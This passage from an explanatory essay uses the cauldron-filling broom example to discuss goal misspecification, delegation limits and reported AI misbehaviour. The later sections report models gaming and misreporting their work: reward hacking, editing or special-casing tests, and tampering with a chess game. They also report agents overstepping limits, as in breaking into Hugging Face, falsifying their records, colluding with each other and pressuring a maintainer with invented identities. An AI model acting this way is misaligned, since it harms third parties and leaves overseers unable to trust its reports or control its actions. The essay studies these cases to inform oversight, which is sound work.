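A cap of c matters only on days when the broom would like to pour more than c, which means days when the right amount is above c − b. On all those days the broom pours exactly c, so the best c is the average of the right amounts on those days. They run from c − b to 1, which gives:

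```
c  =  (c − b + 1)/2          so   c  =  1 − b

expected loss  =  (1 − 2b) × b²  +  (2/3) × b³   =   b² − (4/3) × b³
```

In the second formula, the first term comes from days when the right amount is below 1 − 2b and the cap has no effect. The other term comes from the remaining days, when the right amount is spread evenly within b of the cap.

| b | Best cap | Loss with no limit | Loss with half a cauldron every day | Loss with the cap |
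| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.5 the broom always pours up to the cap, because it would choose to pour at least 0.5 even when nobody is coming.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, summarise what economists have proved about this kind of problem. Holmstrom showed that in the standard case no other set of permitted actions beats a range with a cap. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, let the agent's bias vary with the situation and found that a range is still best unless the bias varies a lot, in which case the owner should allow only two actions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set for much more general preferences and found that a range is best when the owner's and agent's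 preferences are similar enough.

A range can allow too many options if only a few situations arise. Suppose the right amount is always either 0 or 1, and b is 0.3. Given the whole range, the broom pours 0.3 on days when the cauldron should stay empty. If the owner allows only 0 and 1, the broom pours nothing on those days, because 0 is closer than 1 to the 0.3 it wants. It still fills the cauldron on the other days, so the owner loses nothing. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) compares this to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who think the defendant may have committed murder, but definitely didn't commit manslaughter, aren't allowed to convict of manslaughter as a compromise.

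### What the calculation assumes

The owner needs to know how often each amount is right. With b at 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, the loss is 0.09 when the right amount is 0.4 or less and when it is 1, so in the worst case the cap is no better than no limit. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any b up to 0.5, no fixed set of permitted actions guarantees a loss below b².

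Choosing the permitted set at random can lower the worst expected loss. In He and colleagues' example with b = 0.5, one time in three the owner permits only 0.25, and otherwise the agent may choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to 3/16, or about 0.19. Their best rule always permits one low default action, never permits the actions just above it, and sometimes adds a higher range whose limits vary at random. At b = 0.3, however, that rule only reduces the worst expected loss from 0.09 to about 0.081.

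The owner may not know b either. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a simple cap is still best if the owner's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors hurt the owner much more than small ones.

The agent in these models is also much milder than the broom, which always gains from another bucket. The agent wants only a little too much water and would stop by itself once it had poured that much. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI that may be far worse: it wants either to help its designer or to hurt them, and the designer can't tell which. The paper studies how to limit the damage by controlling the AI's information and discretion.

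Above all, the theory assumes that the owner can list the options and enforce the list. In the supper example every option is a number, so a cap of 0.7 covers everything the broom could do. Real options don't fall on a single scale, and the owner doesn't know them all. The theory also assumes that the agent can't break the limit, but the broom would gain 0.009 by removing a ban on C.

### Rewards and bans

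*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employers who can pay for performance but can measure only part of it. If teachers' pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers on piece rates may wear out the machines. In the model, a fixed wage is best when an essential part of the job can't be measured, even if the employer could measure and reward the rest.

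Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the more an employer pays for measured work, the more private activities it should allow its workers. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour's work is worth £20 to the employer, and the worker could instead spend t hours on a private business that earns 20√t pounds. The worker stays with the business until another minute of it would earn less than the commission for a minute's work.

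| Commission per hour | Hours spent on the business | Earnings from the business | Value of the work it displaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £15 | 0.44 | £13.33 | £8.89 |
| £5 | 4 | £40 | £80 |

With the higher commission, the business earns more than it displaces, so the two sides together gain if the employer allows it, but with the lower commission the employer should ban it. A salesperson on commission should therefore have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. Bans substitute for rewards and are most useful when performance is hard to measure.

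This result doesn't apply to the broom. A strong reward for the measured task already discourages the private business, which takes time away from that task, but it encourages flooding the workshop, which raises the broom's score. The flood is more like the worn-out machines, where the employer's remedy is to weaken the reward.

That remedy relies on the assumption that human workers will do a certain amount without a bonus and will divide their time as the employer asks. A broom that scored every outcome equally would have no reason to fill the cauldron. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, but this is hard to do when a single act, pouring water, affects both the cauldron and the floor. So the owner still has a reason to restrict the broom's options, but it differs from the one in their model.

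### Approve plans or forbid them

Arbital distinguishes two ways of restricting an AI's plans. The AI can search as widely as possible outside some forbidden areas, or it can stay within a conservative boundary around plans that people have approved. The AI may use a plan nobody has thought of under the first rule but not under the second.

The table compares the two on the earlier options. E is the float valve, F is endless pouring with a gutter that carries the overflow to the cellar, and G is the same as F except that the gutter leads to the neighbour's house.

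| Rule | Broom's choice from A, B, C, D, F and G | Owner's score | Broom's choice once it also finds E | Owner's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | D | −1,009.0001 | D | −1,009.0001 |
| C and D forbidden | F | −9.002 | E | 0.9995 |
| Only A and B approved | B | 0.99 | B | 0.99 |

The list of forbidden plans gives the best result once the broom has found the valve, but only because the valve happens to score higher than the gutters. The approved list gives the same result no matter how many other plans the broom finds.

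Arbital combines approved plans with the Task paradigm, in which an advanced AI carries out tasks of limited scope instead of pursuing everything people value. A limited task can still go wrong, as the cauldron example shows, but it is easier to say which of the owner's values are at stake. The AI can also restrict its search to plans that are merely adequate. Arbital claims only that this might reduce the problem of unforeseen options, and that it would need other safeguards.

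Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue more formally for limited scope in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when it makes sense to let an agent decide on someone's behalf. If the agent is to handle every possible decision, the owner must expect to agree with it almost completely, in the sense that they would rank any two acts as the agent does after learning what it believes and values. This resembles the earlier proof that no goal much shorter than U_human is safe on every set of options.

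When an agent makes only a limited set of decisions, it can disagree more with its owner without doing harm. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, the owner thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows yet. The agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, and the owner is sure that it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after 40%. If the price turns out to be 0.9, the agent will refuse the bet even when it forecasts 60%, though an owner who knew the forecast would accept. The owner should still let the agent decide, whatever the price, because the owner would never do better by deciding without the forecast. This disagreement is about probabilities, but {A, B} shows that a disagreement about values can be equally harmless.

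### What a short list costs

An owner who approves only A and B gives up the float valve. In the table, the loss is 0.0095 per filling, which is trivial compared with a flood. The loss would be far larger in a task that nobody knows how to do, because the approved list would contain only plans that people already had, and a capable agent is often useful because it finds plans that people missed.

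The owner could approve the valve once the broom proposes it, but would then have to tell good new plans from bad ones. A gutter that empties unnoticed into the cellar may also look sensible.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. It considers someone who reports their preferences to an agent that then acts for them. A restriction can't do all of the following when the person has a single best option:

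- keep the agent from choosing that option when the person reports honestly
- leave the option available through some other report
- leave the person with no reason to report dishonestly

Suppose the valve is the best option, but a rule stops the broom from using it when the owner asks for a full cauldron. If the broom would use the valve when the owner calls the job a plumbing repair, the owner has a reason to misdescribe the job. If no description works, the owner has to do without the valve.

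An approved list is also less restrictive than it looks if the owner approves steps instead of whole plans. C repeats the same step as B, pouring a bucket of water, indefinitely, so an owner who approves that step also approves endless pouring unless they limit the number of buckets. With ten approved steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps. That is too many for the owner to check, and a better search will find more of the sequences that raise the chance of a full cauldron.

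Approving whole plans avoids this, but the owner has to foresee everything the broom might have to deal with on the way. The owner could instead train a machine to recognise plans similar to the approved ones, but the machine's judgement would be another proxy, with the same weakness as a learned goal.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that greater capability can also change the decisions an agent faces. An AI may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating others, and may get into situations its owner would never have met. An owner who trusts it with today's decisions still has to ask whether the decisions it will face later are worse, and can't find out from a list of what people can do.

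Developers restrict today's AI agents by letting them use only some tools, files and websites, running them in a sandbox (an environment cut off from other systems), limiting their time or spending, or making them ask a person before taking certain steps. These limits can prevent much harm without anyone having to describe it. But most of them apply to single steps, so an agent may still combine permitted steps into a plan that its owner would have refused. Some agents have also gone beyond their limits. Requests for permission help only if the person answering understands what the step is for, and an owner asked for the twenty-first time whether to pour one more bucket may well say yes.

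## State the goal in plain language

People use ordinary words, not a utility function, to ask a current AI model to fill a cauldron. The model's knowledge already includes the fact that people don't want a flood. Penalties, impact measures and approved lists all make up for a goal that leaves things out. An instruction in plain language leaves out much less if the agent understands what the owner takes for granted, such as a dry floor.

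### What Barnett argued

A helper can fail you because your instructions don't capture what you want, or because the helper doesn't want to follow them. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's older writing treated both problems as hard, and that GPT-4, then a leading language model, showed the first to be easier than MIRI had suggested.

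His standard is a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. An AI could understand human values and still not meet this standard, since it might lie or say nothing. GPT-4 answers when asked, in words that people can check, so a designer could ask a later model of this kind how good each outcome is and use the answers as the value function.

In Mickey's program, the language model's rating would replace U_broom, and the search would stay the same. The broom predicts the result of endless pouring (C), the language model rates a flooded workshop as bad, and the broom fills the cauldron and stops (B). This removes the first fault, the missing terms, but the second remains because the program still looks for the highest score, which is now a learned proxy. In the discussion under his post, Barnett accepted that a human-level account of our values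 might have strange bugs when something optimises it to the extreme. The experiments with reward models found bugs of this sort under fairly mild optimisation.

Barnett predicted that AIs of the near future wouldn't fail dramatically at the "fill a cauldron" task, but he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people or that alignment is easy. A year later he admitted that careless wording had led people to misread him, and he restated his main point, which was that language models usually do what their users mean and don't follow instructions to a rigidly literal extreme. This is a stronger claim than the original one about a function you can query, because it concerns what models do.

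### The reply from MIRI's side

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had confused an AI's predictions with its preferences. He wrote that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would give a thumbs-up. This knowledge helps, because an AI has to represent human values somewhere before it can pursue them. But he compared it to good ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts, though a lack of them isn't what stops people from building one.

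Another participant in the discussion doubted that having a model to consult changes much. They argued that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is a short program too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison seems weak, because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and can't take in everything the AI knows about the decision. A language model's understanding of people, however, can be part of the same system that makes the plan.

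Soares conceded more, agreeing that sufficiently careful people could point an AI at good values indirectly, for instance by telling it to do whatever they would endorse after long reflection. He expected worse results from pointing it at a language model's imitation of those people, since small flaws in how the model imitates their reflection could grow into large differences in the final goal. But he thinks most of the difficulty is in getting a powerful AI to aim at any chosen target at all.

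### What the older texts say

The texts support MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring. In MIRI's transcript of his 2017 Google talk, Soares says that systems will have to learn our values over time because we can't code them by hand. In a footnote, he considers the suggestion that plain-language instructions will be enough because an advanced AI will understand them. He answers that this understanding is part of the AI's model of the world, and nothing guarantees that it will "leak out" into the objective.

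He adds that the broom has a reason to correct errors in its beliefs but not errors in its goal. Wrongly believing that the cauldron is full would make it stop too early and score badly, but causing a flood doesn't lower its score if its goal mistakenly leaves out floods. It may still do what its owner means until it finds a way to score better.

But Barnett is also right about the texts, which show that MIRI's researchers thought it would be hard to say what we want as well as to make an AI want it. The first difficulty Soares names in the same talk is that Mickey's function omits things Mickey cares about, and he counts designing a good value-learning process as critical work. In a 2016 paper that Barnett quotes, Soares says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

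They also expected language understanding to arrive late. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect the abilities of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky approvingly quoted a remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, an AI would have understood the word "flood" at about the time it became too powerful to correct, too late for its designers to use that understanding when they set its goal. Language models instead learn the word from ordinary text before developers train their conduct.

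This change seems to help the owner. Nobody could plausibly list every place where the owner doesn't want water, but a language model doesn't need the list because it can infer that a flooded cellar counts. Whether it acts on that inference is a separate question, which arguments about what MIRI meant in 2017 can't settle.

### Whether trained networks maximise anything

Defenders of the cauldron example say it shows that, even for a small task, it is hard to rank all outcomes so that an agent can safely pursue the highest-ranked one. They say it was never about a broom misunderstanding the word "full". The obvious reply is that an agent can do a small task without pursuing the top outcome in any such ranking. For example, people already use language models to give robots instructions.

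Alignment researchers Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, and Quintin Pope have made the general case for this. Yudkowsky's argument about taxi fares and bets describes an agent that nobody can exploit, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Turner argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the finished network needn't have reward as its goal. Responding in 2023 to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, Pope wrote that language models predict text without having prediction as a goal, so they wouldn't rearrange the world to make text easier to predict. He expects networks to acquire many values that depend on the situation, as people do.

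On this view, Mickey's program describes a trained broom poorly. A network that has learned to carry buckets until the cauldron is full, and then stop, gains nothing by raising the probability that it is full from 99% to 99.9%.

Soares gives a partial reply in his talk. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who have many goals and use contraception. So a system without a simple utility function can still depart from what its training rewarded once it has more options. Pope objects to the comparison because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it, whereas language models have concepts such as helpfulness long before training ends. This difference makes a good outcome more likely, but it doesn't show that training ties the model's behaviour to the right concept.

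In the discussion of Barnett's post, Turner asked what people know about GPT-4's inner workings that would justify saying it only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. That's a fair challenge, but it applies equally to an owner who is confident that the broom cares about the floor.

The owner can also reintroduce a maximiser by accident. Suppose a network doesn't maximise anything. In 99 of every 100 attempts it proposes to fill the cauldron and stop, and in the other it proposes to pour endlessly. The owner then adds software that collects several proposals and carries out the one most likely to leave the cauldron full.

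| Proposals collected | Chance that the software chooses endless pouring |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |

The network is the same in every row. If the software also queried the network about floods, it would avoid this particular result, but the owner would have to think of adding that query.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, said in the same discussion that an AI might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot with the same values, because the robot has more ways to act on any difference between its values and ours.

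### Motives that don't have to be perfect

If a model's motives are a messy mix that nobody designed, they probably aren't exactly right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such flaws will be fatal once AI systems are powerful enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, disputes this in an essay on their book. He grants that a long-term goal with small flaws can lead to a nearly worthless world if something optimises it hard enough, but denies that a safe AI needs such a goal.

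He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go "rogue", for example by resisting shutdown. The most important motives for this concern the AI's own actions rather than long-term outcomes. An honest person declines to lie without first calculating how much honesty the world will contain, and a broom with a similar attitude would not pour water on the floor.

This might tolerate error, because the broom doesn't need to dislike floods exactly as much as its owner does. The broom gains at most 0.0099 by moving from B to pouring behind a barred door (D), so any aversion to flooding worth more than that keeps it at B.

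The broom does need to recognise harmful plans in order to reject them. If it is averse only to water on the workshop floor, it will still build a gutter to the cellar. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, known as the nearest unblocked strategy, for AIs that have some long-term goals alongside their scruples. He also accepts that non-human motives make it harder to predict how a model will behave in a new situation. His argument gives no extra protection against a model that only pretends to be aligned.

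Carlsmith compares the task to image recognition, where a classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it misreads some pictures that wouldn't fool a person. He also complains that pessimists count a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence but ignore its good behaviour, which is much more common. This is a reasonable complaint about current models, but he also says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power would be extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

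### Models that cheat and say so

An experiment can distinguish what a model understands from how it acts by asking it what the user wants and then observing what it does. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports something close to this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave models programming and AI research tasks and looked for runs in which they got a high score without doing the work.

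In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast version of a calculation. The scoring program compared its output with a correct answer and measured how long it took. o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it, after disabling a step the timer relied on, so the code appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

METR then asked o3 whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" in 10 out of 10 attempts. On some other tasks, o3 consistently but wrongly answered that its exploits were what users wanted.

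METR then tried better instructions on a task where o3 often cheated. It added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The researchers concede that this story was contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

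o3 was unusually likely to cheat on these tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of an earlier o3 version's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, though it may have missed some cases. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

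For the cauldron, this suggests a broom that usually does B but occasionally does something its owner plainly wouldn't want, especially when it can see how its success is measured. The equivalent of o3's code would be a broom that jams the gauge at "full" and leaves the cauldron empty. The broom in the talks is different because it does fill the cauldron, and it floods the room to make more certain that the cauldron is full.

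o3 didn't fail by reading an instruction too literally, which fits Barnett's claim that models rarely fail in that way. Its behaviour also fits MIRI's distinction, because it could say what the user wanted but did something else. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and infers that the model had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and kept doing it in the tests. Turner's account of reward would predict much the same, so the result doesn't show that o3 maximises anything.

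### Tests that contradict the instructions

Deciding whether a program cheats takes careful reading. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid most of that work by making honest success impossible. They took coding tasks that came with a written description and a set of tests, and changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, a test that had expected the answer 2 was changed to expect 3. In another version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They told models to follow the description when it conflicted with the tests, so a program that passes every test has almost certainly broken the instructions.

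The equivalent for the cauldron is a gauge that reads "full" only when there is water on the floor, and a note to keep the floor dry whatever the gauge reads. The agent should fill the cauldron, leave the gauge alone and report that the gauge is faulty.

The models could read and edit the tests, though their instructions forbade editing. They had up to 10 attempts, with feedback on what had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered test. On realistic repairs to large programs, it cheated on 76% of tasks with one altered test and 54% of tasks with contradictory tests. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

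Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, changed its answer according to how often it had been called, or returned an object that would compare as equal to anything. A model using any of the last three methods follows the ban on editing tests but defeats its purpose, much as someone who runs a gutter to the cellar follows a ban on flooding the workshop. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

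### How much better wording helps

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest set told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible, so the owner would share the blame for any cheating. A second set dropped the demand to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under both. The strictest set told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not tailor the code to pass the tests. Under those instructions, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

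On the larger repairs, wording mattered much less. The table gives the cheating rates with contradictory tests.

| Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser | 66% | Not reported | 55% |
| Strict | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Strict, with a way to stop and call a human | 9% | 12% | Much smaller improvement |

For the last row, the researchers told models to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run immediately. Under the ordinary strict instructions, a model that had stopped and explained the error still had to keep taking turns and receiving reports of failure. Having an honest way to stop helped the OpenAI models far more than stricter wording did. Like the float valve, it is an extra option that improves the result.

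It may also explain why wording helped in *ImpossibleBench* but hardly at all in METR's test. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* include what to do instead of cheating, while "Don't cheat" still leaves the model with a score to raise. This is a guess, because the tasks differed in other ways.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped the models from editing them, but it didn't stop the other kinds of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to spot the cheating afterwards, the models caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger repairs.

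With Soares's penalty of 10 for a flood, a broom that chooses between B and C is better than no broom only if it picks C less than about 9.9% of the time. A rate of 54% would be far too high, and even 9% would give the owner almost no benefit. But these tests are harsher than ordinary work, because they leave the model no honest way to get the score. Filling a cauldron that needs only a few buckets is more like the tasks on which o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs.

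A 2025 chess experiment has the opposite weakness, because its instructions left out the rule that mattered. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, often tampered with the game unprompted. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. "Win" doesn't strictly rule out editing the board, just as "fill the cauldron" doesn't rule out a flood, but any person would take both exclusions for granted. In later tests adapted from this game and from METR's work, o3 exploited the set-up far more often than four other models, and often did so even when told not to.

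The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. The 2026 coding study by Zhao and colleagues had milder results. Deliberate exploits were rare, but even the strongest models missed some of the plain-language instructions in the specification.

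## Judge the agent in use

Once the broom is at work, a full cauldron every evening shows only that the broom is scoring well on U_broom. The owner also has to check what that goal left out.

### Score the result and the requirements separately

The owner can go about it like this:

1. Before the first run, write down the stated result (a full cauldron) and make a separate list of the requirements nobody stated, such as a dry floor, no injuries, no use of the neighbour's water and an honest report at the end. The neighbour may think of items the owner would miss.
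2. Check that an honest worker with the broom's equipment could satisfy both lists.
3. Score every run on both lists, using records that the broom can't alter.
4. Read through some of the highest-scoring runs to see how the broom got its score.
5. Repeat the test whenever the broom gets a new tool, wider access or a better planner.

The table shows illustrative results for 100 runs before and 100 after the owner connects a hose. A flood still counts as a loss of 10 for the owner.

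| | Without the hose | With the hose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full cauldron, dry floor | 90 | 80 |
| Full cauldron, flooded floor | 0 | 19 |
| Empty cauldron, dry floor | 10 | 1 |
| Runs that achieve the stated result | 90% | 99% |
| Runs that also meet the requirements | 90% | 80% |
| Owner's average score | 0.90 | −0.91 |

An owner who measured only fullness would think the hose was an improvement. Combining the two lists into one score would also hide most of the damage. If a full cauldron and a dry floor each counted for half the score, the average would fall only from 95% to 90%.

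### Three answers from one set of runs

METR (2026) had to decide how to count such runs when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer.

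| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can lead to very different answers. Suppose a model attempts tasks of four lengths, ten times each, and cheats more on the longer ones.

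| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If left out | If cheating succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls below 50% at about 10 hours. The rate stays well above 50% if cheating counts as success, so the horizon is beyond the longest task. Excluding the cheating runs gives 64 hours, but that figure depends on the only two runs at that length without cheating. METR had the same problem, since excluding cheating runs left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

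The three methods also measure different things. An owner who wants to know how often the job gets done as asked should count cheating as failure. That can underrate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success only measures how often the model gets a passing score. Leaving out the runs with cheating makes sense only if the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

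METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. It also believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

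METR found it somewhat reassuring that the models cheated so openly, because a company that catches this much would probably catch worse behavior too. It could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, if fewer floors are wet after a change to the broom, the owner should check whether the broom is still flooding them and mopping up before the inspection.

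### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises.

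Each agent's goal was limited to extracting one piece of hidden data from a target program. Under its instructions, it had to use a particular weakness in the program, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden data without using the permitted weakness. They believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for this, so they attacked another company to make it look as though they had obtained the data in a permitted way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, and the agents could have passed by simply handing in the data. To predict what an agent will do, its owner therefore needs to know how the agent thinks it will be scored, as well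 as how it really will be.

The Decoder, following OpenAI's first account, reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how the scorer worked was a more important motive. They had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives, and the AI systems labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were for about 30.

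These figures are rough. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and much of their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They also couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents.

The incident resembles the cauldron example in some ways. The goal was small, the agents found options nobody had planned for, and harm to Hugging Face didn't lower their score. OpenAI called the agents' actions a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

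But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the permitted way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets. Suppose the cauldron has a hole so big that buckets can't fill it, and the cauldron is full only while the whole room is under water. Filling the cauldron and stopping (B) now scores 0, while endless pouring (C) still scores 0.999, so the flood penalty needed to rule out C rises from 0.009 to 0.999. A broom that would have behaved well with a sound cauldron can therefore flood the room when the task is faulty.

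The instructions also specified the permitted route. Unlike the broom, these agents went against a limit they had read, and many recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face.

Some agents also put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. A broom whose only goal was to fill its own cauldron wouldn't do that. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate in training, which might explain it. In the sample of 100, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them the work or because they were part of a division of labour.

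The incident also shows why the owner's records must be out of the agent's reach. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made its record show something other than what it did. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, agents misbehaved during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

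| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

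The table can't support precise rates. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's single line of activity, and later agents reused material it left behind, so the runs weren't independent. A clean record over 44 runs is also weak evidence, because a model that misbehaved in 6% of its runs would still get through 44 independent runs without an incident about one time in 15.

AISI gives several explanations that have little to do with the problem the cauldron illustrates. It had switched off the developers' filters against misusing the models for cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The agents also had no specific instructions against deceiving people or using the internet in this way.

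None of these explains all the misbehavior. Filters can block a harmful action, but switching them off doesn't give an agent a reason to try one. The faulty prompts explain only some of the runs, because in others the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and misbehaved anyway. Those runs are the most like the cauldron example, because the agent had the intended option and chose something else.

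The gap in the instructions follows the same pattern. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such a ban. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The access stayed the same, but the agents could do more with it, just as a broom that plans better could do more with the same bucket.

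The agent's beliefs are less clear. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that the software site was probably real, yet the agent seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the test. If so, a mistaken belief was partly at fault, and a goal that counted harm to real people might not have stopped the agent.

This confusion has other causes. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during evaluations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, an article by a manager at a security company, notes that in some of the year's incidents the models had been told they were in a simulation, while a configuration error left them connected to the internet. A broom that floods a real workshop because its owner said the workshop was a stage set has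 made a different mistake from the broom in the talks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

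The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its limits. Similarly, the broom with the hose both fills the cauldron and floods the floor more often. OpenAI could see the decline because it checked whether the model stayed within scope and was honest, as well as whether it finished its work.

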